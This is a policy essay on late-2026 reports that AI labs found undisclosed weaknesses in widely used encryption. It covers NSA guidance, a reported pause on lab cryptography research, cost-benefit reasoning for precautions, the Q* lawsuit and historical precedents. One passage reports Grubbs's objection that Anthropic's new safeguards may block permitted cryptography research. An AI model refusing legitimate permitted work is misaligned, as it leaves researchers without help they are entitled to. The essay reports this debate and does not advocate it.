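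The NSA separately told those who run national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the detailed guidance was mainly for operators of classified and military networks and their contractors. The NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods the government had not approved, including some that many websites use.

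The NSA's release sounded more alarming than the joint statement because it used the words "significant threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the passage, in which those words describe the discoveries *together with* existing worries about quantum computers. The two documents do not contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also does not exclude a threat that is immediate but affects few systems.

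That night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the guidance. Their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) is two sentences long and doesn't mention the discoveries. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something". The others may have known as much, or they may have signed because the advice was sound anyway. The signatures are therefore good evidence that experts favored the move, but weak evidence of how serious the discoveries were.

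Much of the work was already planned. President Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up the transition. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA also had a list of approved methods for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, with a January 1 deadline.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

An official who can't tell whether a claim is true can still compare the expected benefit of a measure with its cost. The measure is worth taking if

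p × L × r > C

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *L* is the loss if it is true and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* is the measure's cost. Suppose a rumored break has a 2% chance of being real and would do $100 billion in damage, and a measure would prevent 25% of that damage. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $100 billion × 0.25 = $0.5 billion, so the measure is worth taking if it costs less than that.

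Dividing the cost by L × r gives the lowest probability at which a measure pays for itself. The table uses the same $100 billion loss, and all its numbers are invented.

| Measure | Extra cost | Share of loss avoided | Pays if the claim is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a planned migration | $50 million | 25% | 0.2% |
| Starting a migration nobody had planned | $2 billion | 25% | 8% |
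| Banning the research | $3 billion | 10% | 30% |

At a probability of 2%, only the first measure passes. Its cost is low because organizations that already planned to replace their encryption would pay for most of the work anyway. The new encryption would also protect them against future quantum computers, even if the rumor is false. The ban would do more harm, by holding back research, and prevent less of the loss, because labs in other countries may find the weakness themselves.

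Switching to new encryption early has limits too. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption can't protect copies they already have. People also make mistakes when they replace security software in a hurry.

The same arithmetic shows why it is usually better to investigate before banning anything. In the example, a ban would gain a net $7 billion if the claim were true and lose $3 billion if it were false. A perfect test would let officials impose the ban only if it was needed. If the claim has a 2% chance of being true, such a test would be worth up to 2% of $7 billion, or $140 million, and a week of expert work costs far less.

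The rule can mislead officials who consider only one disaster. Almost any measure passes if the imagined loss is large enough, even at a tiny probability. But a ban may also carry a small chance of an enormous loss, for example if it leaves a hostile government as the only one that knows of a weakness. The share *r* can then be negative, in which case no probability justifies the ban.

### The reported pause

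On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request came before the RSA rumor began.

Reuters added more on December 6, in a story republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google had paused as well, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. They also described rules the NSA was considering:

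- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Labs would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest US control on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption.

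The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies protect their people and technology from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This denial is narrow, because an agency could ask three labs to stop one kind of research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

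Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention a pause in their joint statement of December 5 either. But they said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Researchers could hardly continue the work at full speed with such models. Sam Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government had "correctly" decided to control how this research proceeds. Some kind of pause therefore very likely took place. Its length and scope are less certain, partly because the news organizations may have relied on some of the same people. VandeHei, writing on the same day as Reuters, wasn't sure that every lab had complied.

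### Does a pause help defenders or attackers?

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. If the labs pause their research, they won't develop new attacks that could be stolen. A pause also gives organizations time to replace weak encryption. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that it could give them between a few months and a year or two. Meanwhile, defenders don't know which encryption methods will fail, and models keep improving. If the labs later resumed the research, they might break several methods in quick succession.

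Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, made the best-known case against slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports caution about disclosure, and says labs should coordinate with security agencies and cryptographers and hold back dangerous details while people assess and fix the problem. But she argues that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have openly tried to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

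Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement to support the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. The companies may have been politely objecting to the NSA's request while announcing their own restrictions.

Security expert Christopher Soghoian put the objection more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But IBM and the NSA did keep an important code-breaking advance secret for about 16 years. In 1974, IBM researchers working on DES, which became the US encryption standard, discovered a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. After talking to the NSA, they kept it secret. Academics published the method only around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it since 1974. However, far fewer people studied cryptography in 1974, and none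 of them had AI models to help.

Whether a secret could last even a year now depends on how far behind other countries' labs are. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz expects them to need about 12 months to make the same discoveries. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of research, so by the shorter estimate most of its lead was gone. By the longer one, a brief pause could still do some good if organizations use the time to replace their encryption.

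Restrictions could also hurt the people who have to fix the weaknesses. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, describes rules Anthropic announced around December 8 that bar customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography. The safeguards apply even to customers in Anthropic's program for verified security work, and the company admits that they may block permitted research, including the design of new cryptography. It expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model. That figure doesn't answer Grubbs's objection, because cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's users and the blocked sessions could include much of their work.

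Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and start-ups won't get. One of Reuters' sources warned that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, an article from a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) likewise argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed.

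Goldwasser's distinction seems the best guide for any restriction that lasts more than a few months. A short pause on the most dangerous work is easier to defend, especially if the labs are close to breaking something that banks and hospitals still use. The public can't tell whether they are, and the officials who can have not acknowledged the request.

### What the December statements confirmed

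By December 8, outsiders could be confident that undisclosed weaknesses existed, but could check very little else about them.

| Question | What officials and companies have said | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses exist? | Yes, according to Anthropic, OpenAI, and US and UK officials | The mathematics itself |
| Which methods do they affect? | Some in current use, but not the new post-quantum standards | Whether RSA is among them |
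| How dangerous are they? | No immediate threat to the public | How much computing power an attack would take |
| When did the labs find them? | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
| Did the labs hide them? | They told the US government "promptly" | How long they waited |

The officials are not fully independent witnesses, because they learned of the discoveries from the labs. But the NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers and had time to examine the work, so its agreement is much stronger evidence than another outlet repeating the story.

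Prince advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" needs replacing, which suggests that these are the weak methods. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a public-key method with shorter keys than RSA, and bitcoin and many websites use it. Grubbs reports that the New York Times also identified it as an area of concern on December 7. But Prince was advising people what to assume, so he may have named more methods than are affected.

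Outsiders cannot check the labs' claim to have acted promptly because the labs are withholding the dates. The labs have a security reason to do so, since the dates might help an attacker work out which model made the discovery. An inspector with access to the records could confirm the timing without publishing it.

### Q* in court

Courts can force people to produce evidence, but only if a case gets far enough. On February 29, 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court. He claimed they had broken an agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, partly by giving Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license, which did not cover AGI.

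The complaint also alleged that OpenAI was developing a model called Q* that was even more likely to qualify as AGI. Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Q* or other models in development were too. If the court had agreed, a three-month-old rumor would have become a legal finding affecting billions of dollars.

But Musk's complaint made the allegation about Q* "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when a plaintiff believes something without knowing it firsthand. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a California court generally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Even if Musk had won at the hearing, the ruling would not have shown whether the allegation about Q* was true.

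To win at trial, Musk would have needed to show that his claims were more likely true than not. That would probably have required internal test results, testimony from the researchers and an agreed definition of AGI. Musk withdrew the case on June 11, 2024, the day before the hearing, so the court never asked for proof or ruled on Q*.

Musk sued again in federal court that August. The case produced the sworn testimony about why the board fired Altman, but the 2026 verdict for OpenAI did not decide what Q* was either. Litigation can uncover a great deal about people's conduct without resolving a technical rumor.

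A complaint can also make a rumor look better supported than it is. The phrase "court documents describe a secret model" sounds official, but the documents may contain only what one side has read in the news. Lawyers need some reasonable basis for what they file, but the law generally protects them from defamation suits over it, and newspapers can usually report it without legal risk. An allegation about a secret model deserves little more weight than the evidence it cites. Sworn testimony from someone who worked on the model would deserve much more.

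### Ignoring a true warning, or acting on a false one

Officials can act on an unverified claim too soon or too late. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, an official US method for generating random numbers, could contain a back door. Whoever had chosen certain numbers in the standard might be able to predict the method's output and break encryption that relied on it. The researchers couldn't prove that anyone had done this, and the method stayed in the standard. In 2013, reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted such a back door, and the standards agency dropped the method the next year.

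Acting on the 2007 warning would have been easy, because the same standard included other methods without this problem. Even someone who thought a back door unlikely had little reason to keep using Dual_EC_DRBG. Ignoring the warning left users exposed for six more years, and no later fix could make the messages they had already sent private again.

Yilei Chen's mistaken 2024 paper was a false alarm. If governments had responded by abandoning lattice-based encryption, they would have delayed protection against quantum computers because of a proof that was shown to be wrong in about a week. They did better by letting experts check it first. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Knodel (2026) makes a related point about the November rumors, that responsible communication can mean waiting.

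In the December case, the government asked organizations to spend money based on evidence they couldn't see. If nobody ever learns what the weaknesses were, some of those organizations may not trust the next warning. Officials could reduce that risk by promising to publish the details once most of the important systems have moved to the new standards.
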